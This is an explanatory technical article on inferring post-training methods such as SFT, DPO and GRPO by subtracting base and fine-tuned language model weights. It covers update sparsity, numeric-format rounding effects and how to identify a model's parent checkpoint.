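# Inferring post-training methods by comparing base and fine-tuned language model weights

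## Post-training methods and the weight difference they leave

Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions, holds a conversation or works through mathematics problems. It does this by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone with the weights from before and after post-training can subtract one set from the other, and the difference contains traces of the training. Inferring a post-training method from weights means using those traces to work out which procedure produced them.

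Qwen3-8B-Base is a pretrained model with about eight billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Another team built Klear-Reasoner-8B, a mathematics and coding model, on top of it. According to *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the team first fine-tuned the base model on example solutions, released the result as Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, and then ran reinforcement learning from that checkpoint (a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training). Many releases don't include such an intermediate checkpoint, so researchers can study only the total difference between the base and final weights.

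Researchers who compare post-training methods on public models need to know which method produced each model. Auditors may want to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. Licence holders can have obligations that depend on where their training data came from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes rebuilding several mathematics and code datasets because the originals had been processed by one of Meta's Llama models, whose licence would have required any model trained on them to have "Llama" in its name. Anyone assessing a release or theft of weights has to consider how much the weights reveal about the developer's method.

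### The usual order of stages

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient reference because its developers published the checkpoint from the end of every training stage. They pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then midtrained it on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning. A long-context stage, which used another 50 billion tokens for the 7B model, completed the base model. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then a preference stage, then reinforcement learning. The boundary between base training and post-training is somewhat blurred, because the developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data.

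Other developers skip stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and mistral-orpo-beta went straight to preference optimization.

### Where the responses come from and what the loss rewards

Every method below treats the model as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with weights $\theta$. The methods differ in the source of $y$ and in the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

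**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on a fixed set of prompts with example responses from people or other models. The loss for a prompt $x$ and example response $y$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which falls as the model gives the example a higher probability. The loss has no term for responses marked as bad.

**Preference optimization** uses better and worse responses, usually from a file that exists before training starts. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as typically following SFT, each prompt has a preferred response $y^+$ and a less preferred one $y^-$, and the loss is

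$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The loss depends on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other. SimPO drops the frozen copy, and KTO uses single responses labelled good or bad.

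In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, the model being trained generates its own responses instead of learning from examples, and an automatic check, such as matching the final answer or running unit tests, scores them. The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses per prompt and compares each score with the group's mean and standard deviation (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). For example, if a group of eight, the size Olmo 3 used, has two correct answers scoring 1 and six wrong ones scoring 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones.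 If all eight are correct, or none, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model's probabilities, but DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves it out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback differs mainly in the scoring, which commonly comes from a learned reward model instead of an automatic check (*SR-OPSD*, 2026).

In **rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT)**, the model generates answers, a check discards the wrong ones, and ordinary SFT runs on the rest. RFT therefore uses the SFT loss on responses sampled from the model itself, as in RLVR. This makes it the most useful single case for working out whether a given trace in the weight difference depends on the loss or on the source of the responses.

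**Distillation from another model's answers**, in its simplest form, is SFT on responses from a stronger "teacher" model. The loss rewards reproducing those responses.

In **on-policy distillation**, the student generates the response and the teacher grades every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to having one's own chess moves graded, rather than watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice rarely reaches. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method. An unexplained update to a recent model could therefore come from on-policy distillation as well as from RLVR.

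Papers define "RL" differently. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts the preference methods DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO as reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for training on the model's own fresh generations. A claim about "RL updates" can be true under one definition and untested under the other, so it is important to check first which models the claim is based on.

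### On-policy data and the size of the steps

Two properties of a training run matter more for the weights than the name of the method, and the first is whether the data are on-policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines on-policy learning as learning from responses sampled from the current model, and off-policy learning as learning from responses from any other source, including older versions of the same model. This is separate from the older distinction between offline and online training, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing. Distillation can be on-policy or off-policy, depending on whether the teacher's signal is applied to the current student's responses or to responses from another source.

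In practice, training data can be more or less on-policy. Large reinforcement learning systems generate answers on separate machines whose copy of the weights is a few steps old. RFT on answers sampled once, at the start, becomes more off-policy as training proceeds. DPO data may come from other models and still resemble the model's own outputs if an earlier SFT stage trained on the same material. Mukherjee and colleagues use "in-distribution" for this broader kind of similarity.

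Why should the weights register any of this? Jiang and colleagues give an identity that helps. The SFT gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest) for an example response $y^*$ equals a reinforcement learning gradient with a peculiar reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

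The implicit reward is zero unless the model generates the example exactly, in which case it is one divided by the example's probability. The reward is therefore much larger for text the model is very unlikely to produce than for text it would have produced anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues use a similar intuition, that a response which already has high probability requires little change, to explain why reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged.

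The identity concerns raw gradients, which the optimizer does not apply directly. Nearly all of this training uses Adam or a close relative, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. This cancels much of the difference in scale, and what remains depends largely on the learning rate, which the developer chooses. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that one Adam step typically changes a weight by about the learning rate, and by at most ten times that under the default settings. In their GRPO runs, rates above roughly $5 \times 10^{-6}$ made training unstable, and they note that reinforcement learning typically uses smaller rates than SFT for this reason.

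Published recipes support that for SFT but not for preference optimization. The first row below comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the stages of the older OLMo 2 on a 1B model. The other rows come from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
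| Olmo 3 7B Think | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

SFT has the largest rate in every row, by a factor of ten or more. DPO's rate is five times RLVR's in the first row, equal to it in the second, and about a twelfth of it in the third.

The size of the weight difference also depends on the number of training steps. For the 7B Think model, SFT took at least 45,000 steps (45.4 billion tokens in batches of a million), DPO about 1,200 and RLVR 1,400. If every step had moved a weight by the full learning rate in the same direction, it would have moved about 2.3 in SFT, 0.0014 in RLVR and 0.0001 in DPO. Real weights move much less, because steps partly cancel and learning rates often decay, but the differences between the stages are large enough to be informative. A tiny update is primarily evidence of a small learning rate or a short run. It is evidence of a particular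 method only to the extent that developers usually train that way when they use that method.

### The matrices that hold the weights

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal layout. The 1.48-billion-weight OLMo-2 model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has 16 layers, and between layers it represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers.

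Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. The query and key projections turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much the second token contributes to the first. The value projection produces the content passed between tokens, and the output projection maps the result back into the main vector. In this model, all four projections are 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next and works on one token at a time. Its "up" and "gate" matrices expand the vector to 8,192 numbers, and its "down" matrix shrinks it back. Normalization weights are vectors that rescale the numbers passing through the layer. Outside the layers, an embedding matrix holds one row for each of the 100,278 tokens in the vocabulary, and a second matrix of the same size converts the final vector into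 scores for the next token.

Each layer of this model has $4 \times 2048^2 \approx 16.8$ million attention weights and $3 \times 2048 \times 8192 \approx 50.3$ million MLP weights, which comes to 1.07 billion over 16 layers. The two vocabulary matrices add 411 million. The MLPs therefore hold 54% of the weights, the vocabulary matrices 28% and attention 18%, while normalization weights make up far less than 0.1%. The overall share of weights that changed thus depends mostly on the MLPs, and every normalization weight could change without noticeably affecting it.

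### The weight difference

For each matrix, the weight difference is the later version minus the earlier one:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}.$$

The subtraction runs entry by entry. A 2×2 case is small enough to work by hand:

$$W_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & -0.20 \\ 0.10 & 0.30 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & -0.16 \\ 0.11 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & 0.04 \\ 0.01 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}.$$

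All four entries changed, but the second row of $\Delta W$ is exactly half the first, so the changes amount to one pattern and $\Delta W$ has only one nonzero singular value. The largest singular value of a matrix, $\sigma_1$, is the greatest factor by which it stretches any input vector. For a 2×2 matrix, the second, $\sigma_2$, is the stretch at right angles to the input it stretches most. $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries, and $\sigma_1 \sigma_2$ equals the absolute value of the determinant. Here the squares add up to 0.0025 and the determinant is $0.02 \times 0.02 - 0.04 \times 0.01 = 0$, so $\sigma_1 = 0.05$ and $\sigma_2 = 0$.

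The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so this update has rank 1. It therefore leaves the output unchanged for some nonzero inputs. For example, $\Delta W$ maps the vector $(2, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$, so the trained matrix gives the same output as the old one for that vector.

Another update adds 0.02 to the top-left entry and 0.01 to the bottom-right, leaving the other two unchanged. The squares of its entries add up to 0.0005 and its determinant is 0.0002, so its singular values are 0.02 and 0.01 and its rank is 2. It changes fewer entries than the previous update but has a higher rank. A "small" or "sparse" update is therefore not necessarily low-rank, though people easily assume it is.

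Exact rank is also sensitive to small changes. Changing the bottom-right entry of the first $\Delta W$ from 0.02 to 0.021 raises the rank to 2, although the second singular value is only about 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the first. For matrices from real models, which have thousands of singular values, the full list of values (the spectrum) is more informative than the number of nonzero values.

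That leaves three measurements of $\Delta W$. The simplest is how many entries changed, counted as the stored values that differ after rounding to the file's number format. The second is whether the change is concentrated in a few singular values or spread over many. The third is where the change lies, both across the model (attention or MLP, early layers or late) and within a single matrix (whether the changed entries fall in particular rows and columns, or coincide with the weights that were already large).

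## Choosing the two checkpoints to compare

A weight difference describes a training stage only if the earlier checkpoint is the stage's parent, meaning the checkpoint that the stage started from. Subtracting any other checkpoint still gives a matrix of the right shape, but that matrix mixes the stage's changes with changes from whatever else happened in between.

### How SFT hides the reinforcement learning after it

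Klear-Reasoner-8B has a public SFT checkpoint, so the effects of SFT and GRPO can be measured separately. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT left only 0.6% of the base model's weights at their stored values, while the GRPO stage after it left 69.5% unchanged. Comparing only the base and final models would not show this difference.

If the developers had not released the SFT checkpoint, others could compare only the base and final models. SFT leaves 0.6% of the weights unchanged and GRPO leaves 69.5% unchanged. If these two sets are independent, the share unchanged after both stages is $0.006 \times 0.695 \approx 0.0042$, or about 0.4%. This is so close to the 0.6% from SFT alone that it would give no reason to suspect reinforcement learning.

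The independence assumption hardly matters here. Unless GRPO happens to move some weights back to exactly their base values, only weights that SFT left unchanged can still match the base model. The share of weights that match is therefore between 0 and 0.6%, however the sets overlap.

GT-Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with GRPO directly from the same base, and Zhu and colleagues found 79.9% of its weights unchanged. Two models with the same base and the same final training method would therefore have 0.4% and 79.9% of their weights unchanged from the base. A low percentage means that at least one stage changed most of the weights, but it doesn't show what other training the developers did. A high percentage is more informative because it makes a stage like Klear's SFT very unlikely at any point in training.

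Other measurements have the same problem. The total difference is a sum,

$$\Delta W_{\text{total}} = \Delta W_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta W_{\text{RL}},$$

and if the SFT term is much larger, it also dominates the spectrum and the location of the largest changes.

### Why the published base may not be the parent

As with an unpublished SFT stage, the parent checkpoint is also unavailable when a developer continues pretraining, for instance on mathematics text, and publishes only the original base. The weight difference from that base then includes the effect of the extra pretraining. Using an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before the midtraining and long-context stages as the base would cause the same error.

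Averaging causes a less obvious error. Suppose a developer averages two checkpoints, $A$ and $B$, starts post-training from the mean, and publishes only $A$. Then

$$W_{\text{after}} - A = \tfrac{1}{2}(B - A) + \Delta W.$$

The first term has nothing to do with post-training, and it is nonzero wherever $A$ and $B$ differ, so it would make a sparse reinforcement learning update look dense.

Averaging weights at the end of training also distorts the count of unchanged weights. If two runs from the same parent each leave 80% of the weights unchanged, in independent positions, their average leaves about $0.8^2 = 64\%$ unchanged before rounding.

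### Finding the parent

The first place to look for a model's base checkpoint is its documentation. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has a metadata field for a model's base. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and unverified, and that over 60% of models on the site document no parent model. A training configuration that gives the path of the starting checkpoint is better evidence than this field.

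You can then check the documentation against the weights. A simple test is to subtract each candidate parent from the model and compare the overall sizes of the differences (the square root of the sum of squared entries). If separate training stages move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, their sizes combine roughly like the sides of a right triangle. If the model's update has size 1, its true parent is at distance 1. A grandparent separated from the parent by a stage of size 3 is at distance $\sqrt{9+1} \approx 3.16$. A sibling whose own update had size 0.5 is at distance $\sqrt{1+0.25} \approx 1.12$. The parent is the closest, but the sibling is only slightly farther away.

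Choosing the candidate with the smallest weight distance finds the parent only if the parent is among the candidates. If the developer never published the parent, this method finds the nearest relative instead. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a model's parent from its child.

Many published tests have a similar limitation. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) computes a score from two models' weights. In its small residual-network and GPT-2 benchmarks, the score perfectly separated independent models from descendants, including fine-tuned, pruned, quantized and LoRA-merged models. It also separated descendants from distilled models, which behave similarly but don't share weights. The score is symmetric, though, so it can show that two models share ancestry but not which descends from the other. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that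 spectra are enough to separate model families, but that telling apart variants of one base takes information about the directions of the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes more generally that similarity alone doesn't show parentage.

Reported accuracy for parent identification also depends heavily on which wrong pairs the benchmark includes. The benchmark in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) has 22 true parent–child pairs and 389 wrong ones, but 337 of the wrong pairs come from different families and only 43 are in its same-family group. A test could therefore score well overall and still confuse a parent with a sibling, which is the kind of mistake that matters here.

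### Witness Overlap: deciding which checkpoint came first

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) uses a third model from the same family, the witness, to work out which of two checkpoints is the parent. If a parent is at the origin of a plane and its two children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the children lie in perpendicular directions from the parent, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first child, the parent is in direction (−1, 0) and the second child is in direction (−1, 1). The cosine is then $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, because both directions include undoing the first child's update. The checkpoint with the lower cosine, or overlap, is therefore the likely parent.

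Li and colleagues measure overlap with two scores:

- **Frobenius cosine** treats each matrix difference as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists.
- **SVD overlap** takes the 16 leading input directions of each difference and measures how far the two sets span the same space, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical).

Each score is an average over matrices, excluding the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalization weights. On real language models, the average cosine was 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child, close to the predicted values.

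The tests covered 176 language model checkpoints in 16 families, with 130 descendants labelled SFT and 30 labelled RLHF (a label that here includes DPO and GRPO). The models had between 124 million and 8 billion weights.

| Task | Frobenius cosine | SVD overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Find the root of a family | 93.8% | 100% |
| Orient a parent–child pair, one witness | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| The same, SFT children only | 96.2% | 95.2% |
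| The same, RLHF children only | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| Tell parent–child from sibling pairs (balanced accuracy) | 82.4% | 68.6% |

Averaging over all available witnesses raised orientation accuracy to 99.4% for the cosine and 100% for the SVD score. An older rule, which treats the checkpoint with the smaller weights as the parent, was 76.9% accurate. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned five base models on three datasets in succession, and the cosine put the three checkpoints in the right order every time.

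The last row of the table comes closest to the question an investigator usually has, which is whether a particular checkpoint is the parent or another descendant. It also has the weakest result, and chance is 50%. The reference answers for every row come from Hugging Face metadata and repository descriptions, which may be wrong.

The 73 cosine errors among 1,542 single-witness decisions are instructive. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the child's and witness's updates as seen from the parent, and $\lambda$ the size of the child's update divided by the witness's. Li and colleagues prove that the rule gives the right answer exactly when

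$$\rho < \lambda/2.$$

If $\rho = 0.01$, for example, the rule fails once the witness's update is more than 50 times the child's. In an extreme case, a small Python fine-tune of SmolLM2-135M, the witnesses' updates were roughly 9,000 to 114,000 times larger than the child's. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree when a light reinforcement learning run is compared with a heavily fine-tuned sibling, which may partly explain why accuracy is lower for RLHF children. The remedy is to choose a witness with an update of similar size, or to use several witnesses.

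Other errors came from updates that point the same way. Three DPO models listed under Qwen2.5-0.5B, from three different accounts, had updates with pairwise cosines of 0.9999 or higher. Independent DPO runs are unlikely to agree so closely. It is more likely that all three started from the same already fine-tuned model, whose update is much larger than the DPO ones. Subtracting Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version instead of the base model would be an easy way to check.

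OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT and OpenThinker-Agent-v1, both listed as children of Qwen3-8B, had a cosine of 0.9985. Their names suggest that OpenThinker-Agent-v1 is the SFT model after further training. If so, and if the later update is at right angles to the SFT update, the later update is about 5% as large. This would be the same pattern as Klear. A cosine near 1 between two supposed siblings therefore suggests that the comparison is missing a parent.

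When Li and colleagues merged two descendants of the same root, Witness Overlap placed the merged model below the root in about 96–97% of single-witness decisions, but the test doesn't identify which models were merged. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is designed to do that. Most merging methods are close to linear, so a sample of the merged model's weights is nearly a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the contributing models, in the same proportions as the full model. A least-squares fit recovers those proportions. The tool reads 100–300 MB of a model, whereas a full 7B model is 15 GB. Its reference models must include the contributors or models close to them.

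Witness Overlap has no answer when there is no third family member, and Li and colleagues didn't test it against deliberate tampering.

### Lining up the two files

Once the parent is settled, the two files have to describe the same matrices in the same way.

1. **Match names and shapes.** Conversion software sometimes renames matrices or adds extra ones. List everything that appears in only one file instead of dropping it silently. If a developer released a LoRA adapter separately, merge it into its base first.
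2. **Check that the order of rows and columns agrees.** It is possible to reorder the neurons inside an MLP without changing the model's output, and entry-by-entry subtraction is then meaningless. Two unrelated matrices of equal size differ by about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times the size of either. A ratio near that for a supposed parent and child means that the order is wrong or the models are unrelated.
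3. **Use one number format.** If the base is in 32-bit format and the trained model in bf16, round the base to bf16 before comparing. Otherwise rounding alone will make almost every weight look changed. Then subtract in 32-bit arithmetic.
4. **Set aside resized embeddings.** Developers often add tokens, such as markers for the start of a user's turn, and each one adds a row to the vocabulary matrices. Match the remaining rows by token and report these matrices separately. They held 28% of the weights in the OLMo-2 model described earlier, so including them can noticeably move the overall count.
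5. **Reproduce a known result.** Comparing a file with itself should give zero everywhere. The two Klear checkpoints should give a figure close to 69.5%.

Converting bf16 files to a higher-precision format doesn't recover what rounding has removed. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) examined released 7–8B models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO and found that rounding had set 26–79% of the entries in their weight differences to zero.

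The number format alone can determine how many weights appear unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared weights just before and after an update in a GRPO run and found that 0.54% were unchanged in 32-bit format, compared with 99.93% in FP8, an 8-bit format.

### Quantized files

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, which can distort the count of changed weights. If only the trained model is quantized, the difference contains rounding error in nearly every weight, so a sparse update looks dense. If both models were quantized the same way, small changes disappear, so a dense update looks sparse.

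Li and colleagues found that converting only the child to 8-bit integers raised the cosine's single-witness accuracy from 94.00% to 99.25%. Accuracy rose because the rounding error appears in both differences measured from the child, which increases their overlap, but in only one of the differences measured from the parent. The same error would ruin a count of unchanged weights.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) gives an extreme example of small updates disappearing. NVFP4, a 4-bit format, allows each weight one of eight magnitudes, multiplied by a scale shared across a block of 16 weights. In one group of matrices, 99.9% of the weights moved by no more than 0.7% of half the gap between allowed values. No stored codes changed at that update size, so comparing them would show 100% unchanged even after a real training run.

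The best solution is to find the original unquantized files. If there aren't any, an analyst can apply the same quantization to the parent, but the share of unchanged weights will probably be too high.

### Was DeepSeek-R1-Zero measured in FP8?

This matters for the frequently cited finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that 86.0% of weights were unchanged between DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They used it to argue that update sparsity survives long training (R1-Zero had over 8,000 steps of GRPO) and doesn't depend on an earlier SFT stage. They say all the models in their experiments are in bf16.

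DeepSeek's own Hugging Face repositories for R1-Zero and V3-Base are both tagged FP8. In the V3 instructions, DeepSeek explains that "we only provide FP8 weights" because it trained the model in that format, and it offers a script for converting them to bf16. Other people have uploaded converted copies, including opensourcerelease's *DeepSeek-V3-Base-bf16* and *DeepSeek-R1-Zero-bf16*.

If Mukherjee and colleagues used converted files, their description would be accurate, but conversion wouldn't solve the problem because the converted numbers are still FP8 values multiplied by a scale. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* puts the gap between neighbouring values in DeepSeek's type of FP8 at about 6–12% of a weight's size, which is about 16 times the 0.4–0.8% gap in bf16.

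For a weight of 0.01, the bf16 spacing is about 0.00006 and the FP8 spacing is roughly 0.001. An update of 0.0001 always changes the bf16 value, but it changes the FP8 value only if the weight was already close to a rounding boundary, which would happen about one time in ten. The FP8 files are therefore likely to miss many updates that would appear in a bf16 file.

The scales introduce an error in the other direction. DeepSeek's format has a separate scale for each block of 128 × 128 weights, usually set by the largest value in the block. If training changes that value, the scale changes, and all 16,384 converted weights can shift slightly even if their 8-bit codes stay the same. The result depends on whether one compares the codes or the converted values, and on how large a difference one ignores. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences up to $10^{-5}$.

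The coarser spacing probably matters more, so 86.0% is more likely to be too high than too low. Estimating the size of the error would require the higher-precision weights from training. The figure isn't directly comparable with those for models released in bf16, and it is weak evidence that sparsity persists over thousands of steps.

Some extra matrices also complicate the comparison. DeepSeek's *fp8_cast_bf16.py* converts the weights using tensors with names ending in "_scale_inv", then drops those tensors from the output. DeepSeek's *README WEIGHTS* describes an additional module for predicting several tokens at once, stored as layer 61 after the main model's layers 0 to 60. The comparison should leave this module out unless both checkpoints include it.

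### Models to practise on

Klear-Reasoner-8B is a good first exercise because both stages have published figures. Tülu 3, a family built on Meta's Llama 3.1, has SFT and DPO checkpoints at 8B and 70B, which Mukherjee and colleagues compared. The OLMo 2 repositories are worth checking to see which stages are available at a given size. Olmo 3 is the most complete of these families. Measuring each of its stages separately, then the total difference from the base, shows directly how much the SFT stage hides.

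## Counting the weights that changed

Once the two files line up, the simplest thing to measure is how many weights training left alone. Mukherjee and colleagues call this share the update sparsity. For a model with $n$ weights,

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n},$$

where $\theta^0$ holds the parent's weights, $\theta^1$ holds the later checkpoint's, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero. If 200 million weights out of a billion differ, the update sparsity is 80%. "Sparse" describes the update here, not the model, which generally has no more zeros after training than before.

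The formula compares the weights before and after training, so a weight that changes and later returns to its original value counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues tracked the weights during a run of PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that scores the individual steps of a solution as well as its answer. About 20% of the weights ended up different, another 8% changed and returned, and the remaining 72% showed no change throughout.

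The share of unchanged weights also depends on the interval between the two checkpoints. Miahi and Belilovsky compared the bf16 weights before and after single steps of GRPO and found about 99% unchanged, and more than 98% even in the steps that changed the most. Figures for a whole training stage can be much lower because changes accumulate, though more slowly than one might expect. In the PRIME run, about 7% of weights differed between one saved checkpoint and the next. If each of 20 such intervals had changed an independent random 7%, only $0.93^{20} \approx 23\%$ of weights would still have matched the parent at the end, but the actual figure settled at around 80%. Much of the change must have fallen on the same weights repeatedly or cancelled out.

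### Which changes bf16 can record

A bf16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and the fraction divides that range into 128 equal steps. Near a weight with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, bf16 values are therefore spaced $2^{e-7}$ apart within that range.

A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6} = 0.015625$ and $2^{-5} = 0.03125$, where adjacent bf16 values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. The nearest bf16 value is 0.0200195, and its neighbours are 0.0198975 and 0.0201416. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bf16 when it saves the model. If training started from the stored bf16 value, the saved number changes only when the precise copy has moved by more than half the spacing, about 0.00006. Rounding therefore removes a movement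 of 0.00005 but turns a movement of 0.00007 into a saved change of 0.00012.

| Weight | Spacing | Movement needed to change the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 0.0000076 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |

The number of weights that change in the file depends on how large the weights already were as well as on how far training moved them. Suppose every step moves a weight by $10^{-6}$, a common learning rate for reinforcement learning, always in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 then changes in the file after two steps, a weight of 0.02 after about 60, and a weight of 1.5 after about 3,900, which is more steps than many reinforcement learning runs have. Normalization weights are often close to 1, which helps explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found them almost untouched.

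### A fixed tolerance or an exact match

Two common ways to decide whether a stored weight has changed are to count any difference and to count only differences above a tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues use a tolerance, treating two bf16 values as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$, "to account for numerical precision limits". They note that PyTorch uses the same default when it checks gradients. The analogy is weak, because a gradient check compares two approximations of one quantity, which will differ slightly even if both are right. Two bf16 files contain exact stored values, so any difference between them means that something changed the weight.

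Zhu and colleagues use a relative test instead. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le \eta \,\max(|w|, |\hat{w}|), \qquad \eta = 10^{-3}.$$

For bf16 files, this tolerance test amounts to bitwise equality. When the spacing is $2^{e-7}$, the larger of two neighbouring values is at most $2^{e+1}$, so any two different values differ by at least $2^{-8}$, or 0.39%, of the larger one. That is about four times $\eta$, so only identical values can pass. An analyst can therefore check whether the two numbers are the same instead of using the formula.

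The equivalence holds for bf16 but not for more precise formats. The other 16-bit format, fp16, has ten fraction bits, and its neighbouring values are only 0.05–0.1% apart. With $\eta = 10^{-3}$, the test would ignore every one-step change in an fp16 file and changes of many steps in a 32-bit file. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026), which studies robot-control models, uses a very similar 0.1% rule, explicitly because training rarely leaves a difference of exactly zero. Comparing a figure from that rule with one from Zhu and colleagues requires knowing which format the weights were in.

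On two bf16 files, the fixed tolerance and the exact match can give different results only for small weights. Weights between about 0.001 and 0.002 have a bf16 spacing of $2^{-17} \approx 0.0000076$, the largest spacing below the tolerance of $10^{-5}$. Above that range, the spacing is at least 0.000015, so every stored change exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance can miss a change of one step just below 0.002, two steps just below 0.001, and five steps just below 0.0005. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a change of about 134 steps that the fixed tolerance counts as no change.

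They also say that a fixed tolerance can err in the other direction, giving the example of 1024.001 and 1024.002, which it would count as different although both round to 1024 in bf16. This error can occur when someone compares 32-bit files without rounding them first. For example, 0.02000 and 0.02002 differ by twice the tolerance, but bf16 stores both as 0.0200195. Files already in bf16 can't contain these unrounded values, so for them the tolerance can only make the unchanged share too high.

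### How much the tolerance hides

Mukherjee and colleagues recounted the changed weights in twelve models at several tolerances. Their results show that the choice of tolerance sometimes makes little difference and sometimes decides the outcome. The last column uses a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, which can hide a one-step change only in weights below about 0.000002, so its counts are very close to those from an exact comparison. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which appears in one row, is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

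| Model | Method | Unchanged at $10^{-5}$ | At $10^{-6}$ | At $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-SimPO | SimPO | 89.1% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Base-SFT-SimPO | SimPO | 91.4% | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 80.8% | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 96.0% | 73.1% | 71.8% |
| Tülu-3-70B-DPO | DPO | 95.2% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-SimPO | SimPO | 86.5% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
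| Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO | SimPO | 76.4% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 81.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| mistral-orpo-beta | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| mistral-orpo-alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% | 68.1% |

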